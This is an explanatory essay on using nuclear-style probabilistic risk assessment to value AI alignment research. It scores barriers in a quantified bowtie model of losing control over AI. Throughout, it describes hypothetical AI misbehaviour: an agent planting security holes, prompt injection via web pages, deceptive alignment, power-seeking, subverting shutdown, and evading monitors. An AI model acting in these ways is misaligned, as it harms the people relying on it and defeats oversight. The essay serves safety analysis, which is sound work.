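# Valuing alignment research that would add safeguards missing from the current risk model

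## How a risk model scores the safeguards it contains

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Funders and laboratories choosing between projects can compare them by how much each would lower the chance of a catastrophe. Engineers in other fields have a standard method for estimating such figures, called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks an accident into events, gives each event a probability, and combines the probabilities into a total risk. An analyst can then change one safeguard in the calculation and see how much the total changes, but can't do this for a safeguard that nobody has built yet, because the calculation has no entry for it.

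Probabilistic risk assessment was developed for spacecraft and nuclear reactors. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces its rise to the Apollo programme. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. That study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex machine.

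### Fault trees, event trees and barriers

Suppose a software company lets an AI agent write code and wants to know the chance that a harmful change reaches its live product within a year. An analyst draws an event tree that starts from an initial event, such as the agent deliberately writing a security hole. The tree splits on whether the automated monitor catches the hole and, if it doesn't, splits again on whether the human reviewer does. Only the branch where both checks fail ends in harm.

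A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from the unwanted event at the top back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. It uses an AND where several things must all go wrong and an OR where any one of them is enough. Working backwards often reveals causes that the forward tree left out. In this example, an outsider could trick the agent into writing the same hole by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. This would work only if the company's input filter missed the instructions and the reviewer missed the code.

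The monitor, the filter and the reviewer are barriers. The failure of one barrier is a basic event, the smallest event in the model that has its own probability. A path is one chain from a threat, through failed barriers, to the unwanted outcome.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose the agent attempts sabotage with probability 0.1, the monitor misses it with probability 0.3, and the reviewer misses it with probability 0.5. The risk from that path is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015. If an outsider attempts the trick with probability 0.2, the filter fails with probability 0.1, and the reviewer again misses it with probability 0.5, the risk from the second path is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.010. The total is 0.025, or 2.5%. Adding the paths slightly overstates the risk, because both could happen in the same year, but the overlap hardly matters with numbers this small.

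The multiplication is more questionable than the addition. A barrier's failure probability, q, must be conditional on everything that has already failed on that path. Planted bugs that got past the monitor are probably harder to spot than average, so a reviewer who misses half of all planted bugs may miss far more than half of these.

### Three scores for one barrier

Let R be the present total risk. Let R₁ be the total if a given barrier is certain to fail, and R₀ the total if it never fails. Three common scores come from these quantities:

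- Fussell-Vesely importance: FV = (R − R₀) / R
- Risk achievement worth: RAW = R₁ / R
- Birnbaum importance: R₁ − R₀

FV is the share of present risk that runs through paths containing the barrier's failure. In *Importance of Basic Events*, Haugen and Rausand define it formally using minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that can cause the unwanted outcome. FV is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the basic event has occurred, given that the outcome has. In a model that adds up separate paths, the formula above gives the same answer. RAW is the factor by which risk would rise if the barrier were removed. Birnbaum importance is the difference in risk between having a useless barrier and having a perfect one.

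In the coding example the reviewer stands on both paths and has an FV of 1.0, against 0.6 for the monitor and 0.4 for the filter. RAW puts them in exactly the opposite order: 4.6 for the filter, 2.4 for the monitor, 2.0 for the reviewer. The reason is that the filter works nine times in ten. Little of the present risk gets past it, so its FV is low, but without it a 1% path would become a 10% path. The reviewer already misses half of what arrives, and losing the reviewer altogether would only double the risk. As long as a barrier has the same failure probability on every path, one formula ties the two scores together:

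RAW − 1 = FV × (1 − q) / q

If two barriers have equal FV, the more reliable one will therefore have the higher RAW.

Each score suits a different decision. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the NRC by Vesely, Davis and colleagues, recommends risk achievement worth (RAW) for finding the features whose reliability is most important to maintain, and risk reduction worth for choosing improvements. Risk reduction worth is R / R₀ and always ranks barriers in the same order as FV. According to the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, FV and RAW are the usual pair in regulatory work, and Birnbaum's measure is occasionally added.

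Unlike the other two measures, Birnbaum importance does not depend on how reliable the barrier is now. Haugen and Rausand suggest that this may be a weakness, since a ranking of today's components should perhaps reflect how often they fail. But it is convenient for valuing a change. Total risk is linear in q, so cutting a barrier's failure probability by 0.1 lowers the total by 0.1 times its Birnbaum importance. In the example, the filter's Birnbaum importance is 0.10, so halving its failure probability from 0.10 to 0.05 would lower total risk by half a percentage point.

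### A bowtie model of losing control of AI

A bowtie diagram joins a fault tree and an event tree at the unwanted event, with threats and preventive barriers on the left and consequences and mitigating barriers on the right. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sketches one, without probabilities, for people losing control of a powerful AI agent. The threats include deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training while it pursues other goals. The barriers include red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and limits on computing power.

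A preprint posted in June 2026 supplies them. By its authors' account it is the first publicly available, fully quantified bowtie assessment of human loss of control over advanced AI, and it covers the period up to 2070. It has six threats, each with two or three preventive barriers. The risk on a path is the threat's probability multiplied by the failure probabilities of its barriers, exactly as in the coding example. With the most likely value for every input, the left side of the bowtie looks like this:

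| Threat | Probability of threat | Preventive barriers, with failure probability | Path risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | 0.15 | Sandboxing 0.60; compute controls 0.40; scalable alignment 0.45 | 0.0162 |
| Power-seeking | 0.18 | Red teaming and audits 0.50; international governance 0.55; compute controls 0.40 | 0.0198 |
| Deceptive alignment | 0.20 | Corrigibility training 0.60; interpretability and monitoring 0.50; scalable alignment 0.45 | 0.0270 |
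| Value lock-in | 0.12 | Value-update protocols 0.55; interpretability and monitoring 0.50; scalable alignment 0.45 | 0.0149 |
| Subverted shutdown | 0.14 | Hardware failsafe 0.65; redundant kill switches 0.60; compute controls 0.40 | 0.0218 |
| Malicious misuse | 0.10 | Access control and licensing 0.45; international governance 0.55 | 0.0248 |
| **Total** | | | **0.1244** |

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems in a runaway loop. Value lock-in means that people can no longer correct a system's goals, and corrigibility is a system's willingness to accept such correction. Scalable alignment covers training methods that should keep working as systems become more capable than the people checking them. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Compute controls limit the chips available to developers and the size of their training runs.

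The total is 12.4%. The preprint's headline figure is a median of 12.8%, from a Monte Carlo simulation that draws every input at random from a low-to-high range, calculates the total, and repeats this a thousand times. This figure is higher because the ranges for four of the six threats extend further above the most likely value than below it. Using the average of each range in the table instead of its most likely value gives 12.9%.

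### What the barriers score

The preprint reports neither FV nor RAW, but both follow from the table. Several barriers appear on more than one path, and it makes sense to treat each of those as a single event, since a treaty limiting computing power would either hold or fail for every threat that depends on it. Scalable alignment sits on the paths for self-improvement, deceptive alignment and value lock-in, which together carry 0.0581 of risk. Dividing by 0.1244 gives an FV of 0.47. If it were certain to fail, those paths would carry 0.0581 / 0.45 = 0.129, the total would rise to 0.195, and RAW is therefore 1.57. The same steps give the rest:

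| Barrier | Number of paths | q | FV | RAW | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable alignment | 3 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 1.57 | 0.129 |
| Compute controls | 3 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 1.70 | 0.145 |
| International governance | 2 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 1.29 | 0.081 |
| Interpretability and monitoring | 2 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1.34 | 0.084 |
| Corrigibility training | 1 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 1.14 | 0.045 |
| Access control and licensing | 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.24 | 0.055 |

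Scalable alignment ranks first by FV, slightly ahead of compute controls. Compute controls rank clearly first by RAW, because they have the lower failure probability and so hold back more risk at present. International governance and interpretability swap places in the same way. A funder who wants to know where the remaining risk is concentrated should therefore use FV, while a regulator who wants to know which safeguard's loss would increase risk the most should use RAW. The FV scores add up to well over 1, because every path runs through at least two barriers and counts in full toward each one's score, so they can't be used as shares for dividing up a budget.

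The Birnbaum column matches the preprint's own sensitivity test. In that test, moving scalable alignment to the favourable end of its range, from 0.45 to 0.35, lowered the risk from about 12.8% to 11.5%. A Birnbaum importance of 0.129 predicts a fall of 1.29 percentage points. Scalable alignment was the most influential group of barriers tested, but the test did not include compute controls as a group. Based on the table, a change of the same size in compute controls would have moved the total risk further, by 1.45 points.

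### How far to trust these numbers

The inputs are weak. Eleven of the seventeen entries for preventive barriers, including every entry for compute controls and interpretability, carry a note that there is "no direct quote" behind some or all of the figure, which the authors inferred from something related. The sandboxing figure relies on the "AI box" experiments, informal games in which one person played an AI and tried to talk another into letting it out. For scalable alignment, the notes cite general estimates, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, none of which measures how often a training method fails.

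The agreement between the preprint's total and expert opinion is also less reassuring than the preprint suggests. Overall expert estimates of catastrophe went into several of the inputs, so a similar total was to be expected.

The calculation also multiplies the barriers' failure probabilities as if they were independent, although a system that can deceive its trainers may well be able to deceive its monitors. The authors acknowledge that this could lead them to underestimate the risk. In the worst case, the barriers on each path would fail together as often as their separate figures allow. Each path would then be only as safe as its best barrier, and the total risk would be about 38% instead of 12.4%.

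The model also treats the six threats as mutually exclusive. Their probabilities add up to 0.89, which would mean an 89% chance that exactly one of them occurs by 2070. In practice they overlap heavily, since a power-seeking system would have obvious reasons to deceive its developers and resist being switched off. Treating the paths as independent changes the total only modestly, to 11.8%, but the overlap could affect the scores more. If a system can reach the same outcome by two routes, blocking one achieves less than its FV implies.

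These assumptions also explain the most misleading number in the preprint, its 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. The interval is narrow mostly because the simulation draws more than twenty inputs separately, so a high draw for one tends to cancel a low draw for another. The preprint treats the narrowness as a sign of robustness, but errors in expert judgement are unlikely to cancel in this way, because the same optimism or pessimism probably affects all the estimates. The preprint reports that moving just the six threat probabilities together, to the bottom and then the top of their ranges, gives totals of 8.2% and 17.9%. Moving all the preventive barriers together in the same way gives 6.6% and 20.8%.

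The right side of the bowtie has more serious problems. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale. This figure is meant to assume that control has already been lost, but the stated formula multiplies by the probability of losing control. Without that factor, the base inputs add up to about 14, which is above the scale's maximum. The low figure is therefore not evidence that a loss of control would be mild.

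The model is still useful as a worked example because it has explicit paths, named barriers and a number for each, which the scoring method requires. But its 12.4% should not be treated as a forecast.

### What other frameworks offer

Better-developed frameworks exist, but they do not provide replacement numbers for loss of control. Jackson and colleagues say that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still mainly qualitative, with few ways to assign probabilities to scenarios or compare their importance.

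Wisakanto and colleagues' PRA for AI framework is strongest at finding hazards. Assessors work through a taxonomy of an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace paths between these and harm in both directions and record their assumptions in a workbook. They choose likelihoods from nine broad bands, the highest covering odds from 1:1 to 1:10, because the framework's developers regard exact probabilities for unprecedented events as false precision. That is reasonable, but it makes the output poorly suited to scoring safeguards. A safeguard that cut the risk from 12.4% to 11.4% would leave it in the same band. The framework's report card also takes the highest risk level among the scenarios in a group, so it would not show an improvement in any lower-risk scenario. The taxonomy includes loss of control,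 but assessors have to supply the estimates themselves.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, comes much closer to what barrier scoring requires. It sets out six steps. An analyst picks representative scenarios, breaks each into measurable parts (how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely each step of an attack is to succeed, and how much damage follows), and estimates the baseline risk without AI. The analyst then selects indicators such as benchmark scores, asks experts how a given score would change each part of the model, and runs a simulation that combines the answers into a total. Experts estimate each attack step on the condition that the earlier ones have succeeded, which is the right definition of a failure probability. The method can also represent a shared cause,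 such as an attacker's skill, as a single factor that affects several steps. The paper acknowledges gaps, including that the method ignores the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, and that it probably understates extreme losses.

So far SaferAI has applied the method to cyberattacks and reported the results in a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Cybersecurity has incident records to draw on and experts who can catch mistakes. To test whether an expert would catch them, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities to review, including three they had falsified, and he objected to all three. They intend the method to cover loss of control as well, but note that the baseline step works differently there because that risk doesn't exist without AI.

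Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, doubt that the extension can work yet. They argue that there is no agreed way to divide the path to loss of control into steps, no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate, and that tests of what AI systems are inclined to do are still too immature to use as inputs. They also object that fault trees, event trees and bowties are designed to find parts that fail after an identifiable trigger, whereas control could be lost gradually through the interaction of parts that each work as designed. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* suits gradual loss better. It models a race in which AI systems become better both at evading monitors and at helping people build monitors, and people who fall behind lose the help they needed to catch up. Such a model may describe the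 problem more accurately, but it does not provide a ready-made list of barriers to score.

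## Why an absent safeguard has no score, and which research this affects

Even with a better list of barriers, Fussell-Vesely importance (FV), risk achievement worth (RAW) and Birnbaum importance can rank only what is on the list. *Reliability Importance Measures* (Borgonovo, 2022) starts from a structure function, which takes the state of every component, working or failed, and returns the state of the whole system. All three scores depend on that function.

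An unbuilt safeguard is not one of the function's inputs. An analyst could add it as an input that affects nothing, but the formulas would then give it an FV of 0, a RAW of 1 and a Birnbaum importance of 0, the same scores as anything irrelevant to the risk. A funder who ranked projects by these scores would put every new kind of safeguard last, however much risk it might remove.

### Scores change with the model around them

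The NRC document that describes FV and RAW as the usual pair is a February 2000 letter from the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which the commissioners had asked to assess these measures. In it, the committee mostly warns about them. It objected that the scores depend heavily on the scope and quality of the risk assessment, so an incomplete treatment of fires or human performance distorts them. It also noted that analysts usually score components one at a time, although a decision may affect a whole group. In the bowtie model of losing control of AI, for example, the total risk would rise by 1.2 percentage points without the hardware failsafe and by 1.5 without the redundant kill switches, but by 3.4 without either, which is more than the two separate increases combined.

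The committee preferred to calculate the total risk under each option and compare the totals. It accepted importance scores where that calculation is difficult, such as when regulators decide which of a plant's many parts need special quality controls. The bowtie has only eleven distinct preventive barriers, and recalculating its total risk takes seconds, so there is little reason to rely on scores.

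Four months earlier, ACRS's *Proposed Plans for Developing Risk-Informed Revisions to 10 CFR Part 50* (1999) had covered the problem in more detail, using a hypothetical reactor with only one possible accident. Something goes wrong once in 100 years of operation and the protection system fails one time in 100, so the core is damaged once in 10,000 years. The protection system has an FV of 1 and a RAW of 100. If the operator adds several more protection systems, core damage becomes much rarer and the plant depends far less on the original system. Yet that system's FV is still 1 and its RAW is still 100, because the new failure probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator of each ratio and cancel.

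The same thing would happen in the bowtie. A new barrier that failed half the time and was on all six paths would cut the total risk from 12.4% to 6.2% without changing any FV or RAW. If it were only on the deceptive alignment path, the total would fall to 11.1%, and compute controls would overtake scalable alignment as the barrier with the highest FV, by 0.52 to 0.40, even though compute controls themselves had not changed.

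The committee's other calculation adds earthquakes and similar external events to the same imaginary reactor. If these damage the core once in 1,000 years, the protection system's FV drops from 1 to 0.09 and its RAW from 100 to about 10, although it protects the plant as well as before. Conversely, a loss-of-control model that omits a path gives FVs that are too high. Differences in total risk are less sensitive to omitted paths. If the bowtie lacks a seventh path that a project would not affect, the project still removes the same number of percentage points of risk.

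### Following the scores through a real change

In *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, Laitonen and Niemelä track the scores while they rebuild a simple system of one pump, one valve and one pipeline. If any of the three fails, the flow stops. The pump has a 1% chance of failing and the other two are far more reliable, so the system's failure probability is also about 1%. Laitonen and Niemelä then add a second valve and a second pump in parallel, with the new pump ten times as reliable as the old one. This lowers the system's failure probability to about 0.002%.

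The pipeline's FV rises from 0.001 to 0.47 and its RAW from 99 to 47,400, although the pipeline itself hasn't changed. Its Birnbaum importance stays at 1.00. Laitonen and Niemelä conclude that analysts who want to follow changes should use Birnbaum importance together with the failure probability instead of FV and RAW. This is good advice for components that already exist, but it doesn't help with the second pump, which has no score of any kind in the first model. In the second model the pump's RAW is 479, which matches the factor by which the new pump and valve together cut the risk. That score would have justified buying the pump, but it can be calculated only from a model that already includes it.

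Zhu (2004), in *Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, comes closest to scoring what a risk model leaves out. Zhu measures how far total risk changes when an analyst omits an event, and how far the omission changes the calculated effect of a proposed decision. In one case, the proposal was to let a reactor's cooling-water pump stay out of service for 100 hours instead of 25. Two common-cause failures, in which a single cause disables a pair of pumps, had fairly low FV and RAW, but leaving them out made the calculated increase in risk much too small. An AI risk model that ignores shared causes could misjudge a new safeguard in the same way. However, Zhu's measures require the analyst to know what the missing event is and where it belongs in the model.

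People may also rearrange a system once one part improves. Si, Levitin and colleagues (2014), in *Importance analysis for reconfigurable systems*, point out that traditional importance measures ignore such changes. In their examples, the best arrangement changes as one component becomes more reliable, and that component's importance sometimes rises and sometimes falls. An AI developer with a much better monitor might give its agents more freedom or drop a slower check. Scores calculated beforehand would reflect neither decision.

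### Choosing a set of safeguards instead of ranking them

Borgonovo, Cillo and Smith (2018) observe in *On the Relationship between Safety and Decision Significance* that engineers use the same importance measures before and after building a system. They argue that a designer instead needs to know whether a component's success or failure could change the decision from accepting the design to rejecting it.

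Youngblood (1998), in *Applying Risk Models to Formulation of Safety Cases*, goes further and objects to selecting components by rank at all. Components work together to protect a plant, and the value of including one depends on which others are there. Every importance score assumes that all the other components in the model remain in place, so a low score doesn't show that an engineer can safely leave a component out.

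Youngblood's alternative is top event prevention analysis, named for the unwanted event at the top of a fault tree. The analyst looks for a prevention set, a group of basic events that would make the accident impossible if none of them occurred. Such a set must include at least one event from every minimal cut set. For more protection, the analyst can require two or more from each.

Blanchard and Youngblood, in *Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization Case Study*, compared the two approaches on a nuclear plant. They wanted to know which of about fifty groups of components inside the containment building needed certification to survive accident conditions. They added an event for each group's failure in each kind of accident and set its probability to 1, in effect assuming that no group had certification. They then selected groups by each method and recalculated the risk with only those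 groups protected:

| Selection method | Groups protected | Core-damage accidents per million years |
|---|---|---|
| Original assessment, without the added failures | – | 24 |
| Importance scores | 13 | 180 |
| Top event prevention | 17 | 25 |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward top event prevention because that method protected four more groups. Blanchard and Youngblood acknowledge that a lower threshold for the importance scores might be needed to keep the risk near its original level. Still, the result supports Youngblood's objection that the highest-ranked components may not together provide a complete means of stopping an accident.

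In the bowtie, scalable alignment, compute controls and international governance would form a prevention set because together they cover all six paths. But top event prevention also lets an analyst exclude components that fail too often, and this removes every preventive barrier in the bowtie, since even the most reliable one fails 40% of the time. The method can therefore show that a model has no dependable set of barriers. Youngblood adds that tracing complete routes to success helps engineers notice components missing from the model, but neither step puts a value on the missing safeguard.

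### Why a second copy is easier to value than a new kind of safeguard

Reliability engineers do score one kind of absent component, a spare. *Redundancy importance and allocation of spares in coherent systems* (1992) defines redundancy importance relative to the available spares and uses it to decide where they would help most. The usual calculation appears in *Redundancy schemes for engineering coherent systems via a signature-based approach* (2017). If a component works with probability p and its spare with probability pₛ, the engineer replaces p with 1 − (1 − p)(1 − pₛ). Equivalently, if q and qₛ are their probabilities of failure, q becomes q × qₛ, because the pair fails only when both fail.

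According to *The increase in reliability and mean time to failure of a system* (1989), the resulting gain is a function of the original component's Birnbaum importance. In the notation used for the bowtie, this gives:

Reduction in risk = Birnbaum importance × q × (1 − qₛ)

In the software company example, the reviewer has a Birnbaum importance of 0.05 and misses half of all planted bugs. A second, equally good reviewer would lower the risk by 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125, halving it. In the bowtie, a second set of compute controls would remove 3.5 percentage points of risk, and a second set of scalable alignment techniques would remove 3.2.

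These figures assume that the copy fails independently of the original, which is doubtful. Two reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same bugs. *Relationships between Importance Measures and Redundancy in Systems with Dependent Components* (2019) extends the theory to related failures and proves that, under some assumptions, a spare still helps more at the more important component. The size of the gain depends on how closely the failures are related.

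A copy of an existing safeguard affects the same paths as the original, and the original's record gives at least a first estimate of how often the copy will fail. A new kind of safeguard has no original to draw on, so someone must decide which paths it would affect and estimate how often it would fail after the other barriers on those paths had already failed. But a safeguard that works on a different principle is less likely to share the weaknesses of the old ones.

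The analyst can give such a safeguard an entry by adding a placeholder event with a failure probability of 1, which leaves today's total unchanged. RAW is still useless for it, because a component already modeled as failed cannot increase the risk by failing. Blanchard and Youngblood had this problem with the events they added.

### Sorting research by what success would change

So before valuing a research project, an analyst has to ask what the risk model would look like if the project succeeded. This question has four possible answers, and more than one can apply to the same project.

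| Class | What success would change | What happens in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Better barrier | An existing barrier fails less often | Its q falls, and Birnbaum importance gives the reduction in risk |
| (b) New barrier | Existing paths gain another barrier | The model needs a new entry |
| (c) Different paths | A path disappears or another replaces it | The list of paths changes |
| (d) Better model | People learn which paths and dependencies are real | The risk stays the same until someone acts on the finding |

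Research agendas rarely follow these lines. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international statement of research priorities for AI safety, organizes its main chapters by area of work: risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control, and societal resilience. A project on trustworthy systems could improve an existing training method or produce a system so different that some of the present paths no longer apply.

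Anti-scheming training is a fairly clear case of (a). It teaches a model to consult written rules against deception before it acts. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, tried it in 2025. The bowtie's deceptive alignment path already includes two training methods as barriers, namely corrigibility training and scalable alignment. If anti-scheming training works, one of those barriers fails less often.

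Interpretability audits are harder to classify. Anthropic tested such an audit in 2025 by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenging teams of researchers to find it, partly by examining the model's internal workings. A company would add a barrier (b) if it made the audit a separate condition of release, but would improve an existing one (a) if it gave the same tools to its current monitoring team.

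Non-agentic designs belong mainly in (c). The best-known is Scientist AI, proposed in 2025 by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Using it in place of AI agents would remove the threats that start the power-seeking and deceptive alignment paths. But its designers also suggest using it as a guardrail that checks the actions of other developers' agents before they are carried out. In that role it would be a new barrier, because it would block existing paths without removing them. A proposal's class depends on how people would use the result, so a proposal that leaves this open can't yet have a single value.

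*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), an example of (d), divides the risk into three factors: whether a model has a misaligned motive, whether it has capabilities that could cause severe harm, and whether it can evade monitoring. The bowtie has six separate threats, and interpretability and monitoring appear on only two of their paths. Evidence that the ability to evade monitors matters on every route to loss of control would be a reason to redraw the bowtie. Such evidence could change which safeguards people choose to build, though it would not make any AI system safer by itself.

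Work that proposes new paths needs to be valued more carefully. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) focuses on what could go wrong as companies use AI to automate their own AI research. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses a hazard analysis method from safety-critical engineering to look for causes across the whole system of people and technology. Adding a path from either paper to the bowtie would raise its calculated total, although the world would be no more dangerous. An analyst who valued research only by how much it lowered that total would give such work a negative value. These projects fit (d) to the extent that they help people decide between models, since a rival model with no evidence behind it only adds to the uncertainty.

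### Telling a better barrier from a new one

Whether research adds a missing safeguard depends on what the risk model already includes. The interpretability audit would clearly be a new barrier in a model with no interpretability entry. But the bowtie already has an "interpretability and monitoring" barrier on the deceptive alignment and value lock-in paths, with a failure probability of 0.5, so the audit could be part of that barrier or an addition to it.

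The audit is a new barrier if it could still stop the path after the existing barrier has failed. This is the case if a different team conducts it later and can block the release on its own authority. If the audit only informs the monitoring team's decision, it can't stop the path once that decision has gone wrong, so it is an improvement to the existing barrier.

The analyst should repeat the question for each path. An audit might also catch a system preparing to subvert its own shutdown. The bowtie has no interpretability entry on that path, so the audit would be a new barrier there, even if it only improved an existing one on other paths.

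Both treatments give the same answer if the analyst applies them correctly. Suppose the audit misses 60% of the dangerous systems that monitoring has already missed. The two paths with an interpretability entry carry 4.2 percentage points of risk, so a new barrier with a failure probability of 0.6 would remove 40% of that risk, or 1.7 points. Treating the audit as an improvement instead lowers the existing barrier's failure probability from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Multiplying this reduction of 0.2 by the barrier's Birnbaum importance of 0.084 also gives 1.7 points.

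The choice has a larger effect on what evidence researchers need. To value the audit as an improvement to monitoring, they can test the whole monitoring process with and without it. To value it as a new barrier, they need to know how it performs on the systems that monitoring missed. Those are probably the hardest ones to catch, so a success rate from typical test models would overstate the audit's value.

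### Two ways to sort a project wrongly

An analyst might count the audit twice by lowering the existing failure probability to 0.3 because of it and also adding it as a new barrier. The calculated reduction would then be 2.7 percentage points instead of 1.7. This mistake is easy to make when different people estimate different parts of a model. Analysts can catch it by tracing each changed number back to its evidence and checking whether the same experiment supports two entries on one path.

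A less obvious form of double counting can come from the original number. The bowtie covers the period up to 2070. The note behind the 0.5 for interpretability and monitoring cites a RAND report for the claim that monitoring detects about half of deceptions, and adds that interpretability lags behind AI capabilities. The note doesn't specify whether the figure describes today's tools or tools that may exist decades from now. If the figure already assumes steady progress, giving a project credit for part of that progress counts it twice. The analyst can check by estimating what the failure probability would be if nobody did the research. If the estimate is higher than 0.5, the model already includes some of the project's benefit.

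The other common error is to enter a whole research agenda as one barrier. Suppose an analyst put all research on AI control, which aims to contain and monitor systems that may be misaligned, on all six paths with a failure probability of 0.5. That entry would remove 6.2 percentage points from a total risk of 12.4%. The analyst could then credit the full amount to any project with "AI control" in its title, and three such projects would be credited with 18.7 points, more than the total risk. Even when the sums are more plausible, a warning sign is that nobody can describe a particular occasion on which the barrier would work or fail. The bowtie's own entry for scalable alignment comes close to this error, since it covers many training methods with a single number.

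The remedy is to divide the agenda until each entry has a definite chance of stopping a path, but an analyst can divide it too far. An audit tool, for example, stops nothing unless someone reads the result and has the authority to halt the release. The barrier is the whole chain from detection to action, as in Youngblood's complete routes to success, and a project that improves the tool contributes one part of that chain.

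## Adding a missing safeguard to the model and finding the most it could remove

To value a new barrier on existing paths, an analyst first lists every path the barrier could interrupt, then adds a placeholder event to each one. The analyst sets the event's failure probability q to 1 so that the total risk stays the same.

The model can now show what would happen if q fell. Let R be the present total risk, as before, and let B be the combined risk of the paths that have the placeholder. The other paths carry R − B, which the new barrier can't affect. The paths with the placeholder carry q × B. Adding the two gives the total risk for any value of q:

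R(q) = (R − B) + qB = R − (1 − q)B

The new barrier therefore removes (1 − q)B. The most it could remove is B, which happens if it never fails. An analyst can calculate B without knowing q, which takes much more evidence to estimate.

The three importance scores for the placeholder follow from the same formula. With q at 1, the total if the barrier is certain to fail is simply the present total, so:

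- RAW = R / R = 1
- FV = (R − (R − B)) / R = B / R
- Birnbaum importance = R − (R − B) = B

RAW is always 1, so it doesn't help here. Birnbaum importance is the most risk the safeguard could remove, in percentage points, and FV is that amount as a share of total risk.

If a barrier works better on some paths than on others, each path gets its own q, and the reduction is the sum of each path's risk times its (1 − q). The ceiling doesn't change. If several threats can occur together, adding up path risks slightly overstates B, so the analyst should instead subtract the total risk with q at 0 from the total risk with q at 1.

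### The ceiling for an interpretability audit

An AI developer could make an interpretability audit by an independent team a condition of releasing any new system. In the bowtie, this audit could plausibly interrupt the paths for power-seeking, deceptive alignment and value lock-in. These paths carry 0.0198, 0.0270 and 0.0149 of risk, so B, their sum, is 0.0617. The audit could therefore remove at most 6.2 percentage points, or 49.5% of the total risk, lowering it from 12.4% to 6.3% if the audit were flawless.

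An audit looks less promising on the other three paths. Recursive self-improvement could run out of control inside a laboratory before there is anything to release. On the bowtie's misuse path, people turn an aligned system into a weapon, and an audit of its goals might find nothing wrong. Subverted shutdown is less clear, because auditors might notice a system planning to resist being switched off.

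Power-seeking is also open to dispute. That path already has a barrier called "red teaming and audits", whose failure probability may include some of what the new audit would do. A system might also begin to accumulate resources only after its release, in circumstances that the auditors never examined. Leaving power-seeking out lowers the ceiling by a third:

| Paths the audit could interrupt | Ceiling (percentage points) | Share of total risk |
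|---|---|---|
| Deceptive alignment only | 2.7 | 21.7% |
| Deceptive alignment and value lock-in | 4.2 | 33.6% |
| The same two and power-seeking | 6.2 | 49.5% |
| The same three and subverted shutdown | 8.3 | 67.1% |

Whether the audit works on the power-seeking path can matter as much as the quality of the audit. With a failure probability of 0.5, the audit would remove 3.1 points if it works on that path and 2.1 if it doesn't. To remove 3.1 points without that path, the auditors would have to lower their failure probability to about 0.26. When people disagree about whether a safeguard works on a path, it makes sense to report the ceiling both with and without that path.

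The ceiling also depends on the rest of the model. Setting the probabilities of all three threats to the bottom of the preprint's ranges gives a ceiling of 4.3 points, and setting them to the top gives 9.0. If the existing barriers on each path fail together as often as their separate figures allow, the assumption that raised the total to about 38%, the ceiling for the same three paths rises to 21.6 points. Each ceiling is a limit within one model, so the real benefit could be larger if the model understates the risk on those paths.

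### Why the scores mislead once the audit exists

An analyst might be tempted to give the audit a realistic q and then score it like any other barrier. The results are odd:

| Audit's failure probability | Total risk | FV | RAW | Birnbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no audit) | 12.4% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.062 |
| 0.75 | 10.9% | 0.42 | 1.14 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 9.4% | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.062 |
| 0.25 | 7.8% | 0.20 | 1.59 | 0.062 |
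| 0 (perfect audit) | 6.3% | 0.00 | 1.98 | 0.062 |

A better audit has a lower FV, because less of the remaining risk comes from failures it misses. RAW correctly rises as the audit improves, but it levels off at R / (R − B), which is just under 2.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's policy organisation, ran into the same difficulty when it needed a test to identify unbuilt plant improvements that would substantially improve safety. Its *Model SLR New and Significant Assessment Approach for SAMA* (2019) works through an improvement that would halve the risk if it were perfectly reliable. The improvement's FV depends heavily on the reliability that the analyst assumes, while its RAW approaches 2 as the failure probability approaches 0. The guidance therefore uses the share of the plant's accident costs that the improvement would remove, rather than using either score directly,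 and treats 50% or more as potentially significant.

Half is a reasonable threshold for that purpose, since plant engineers already treat a RAW above 2 as a sign of importance. But the audit would fall just below it at 49.5%, and would be well above it if subverted shutdown were included. A funder would be unwise to base a decision on a shortfall of half a percentage point.

### How nuclear regulators value improvements nobody has built

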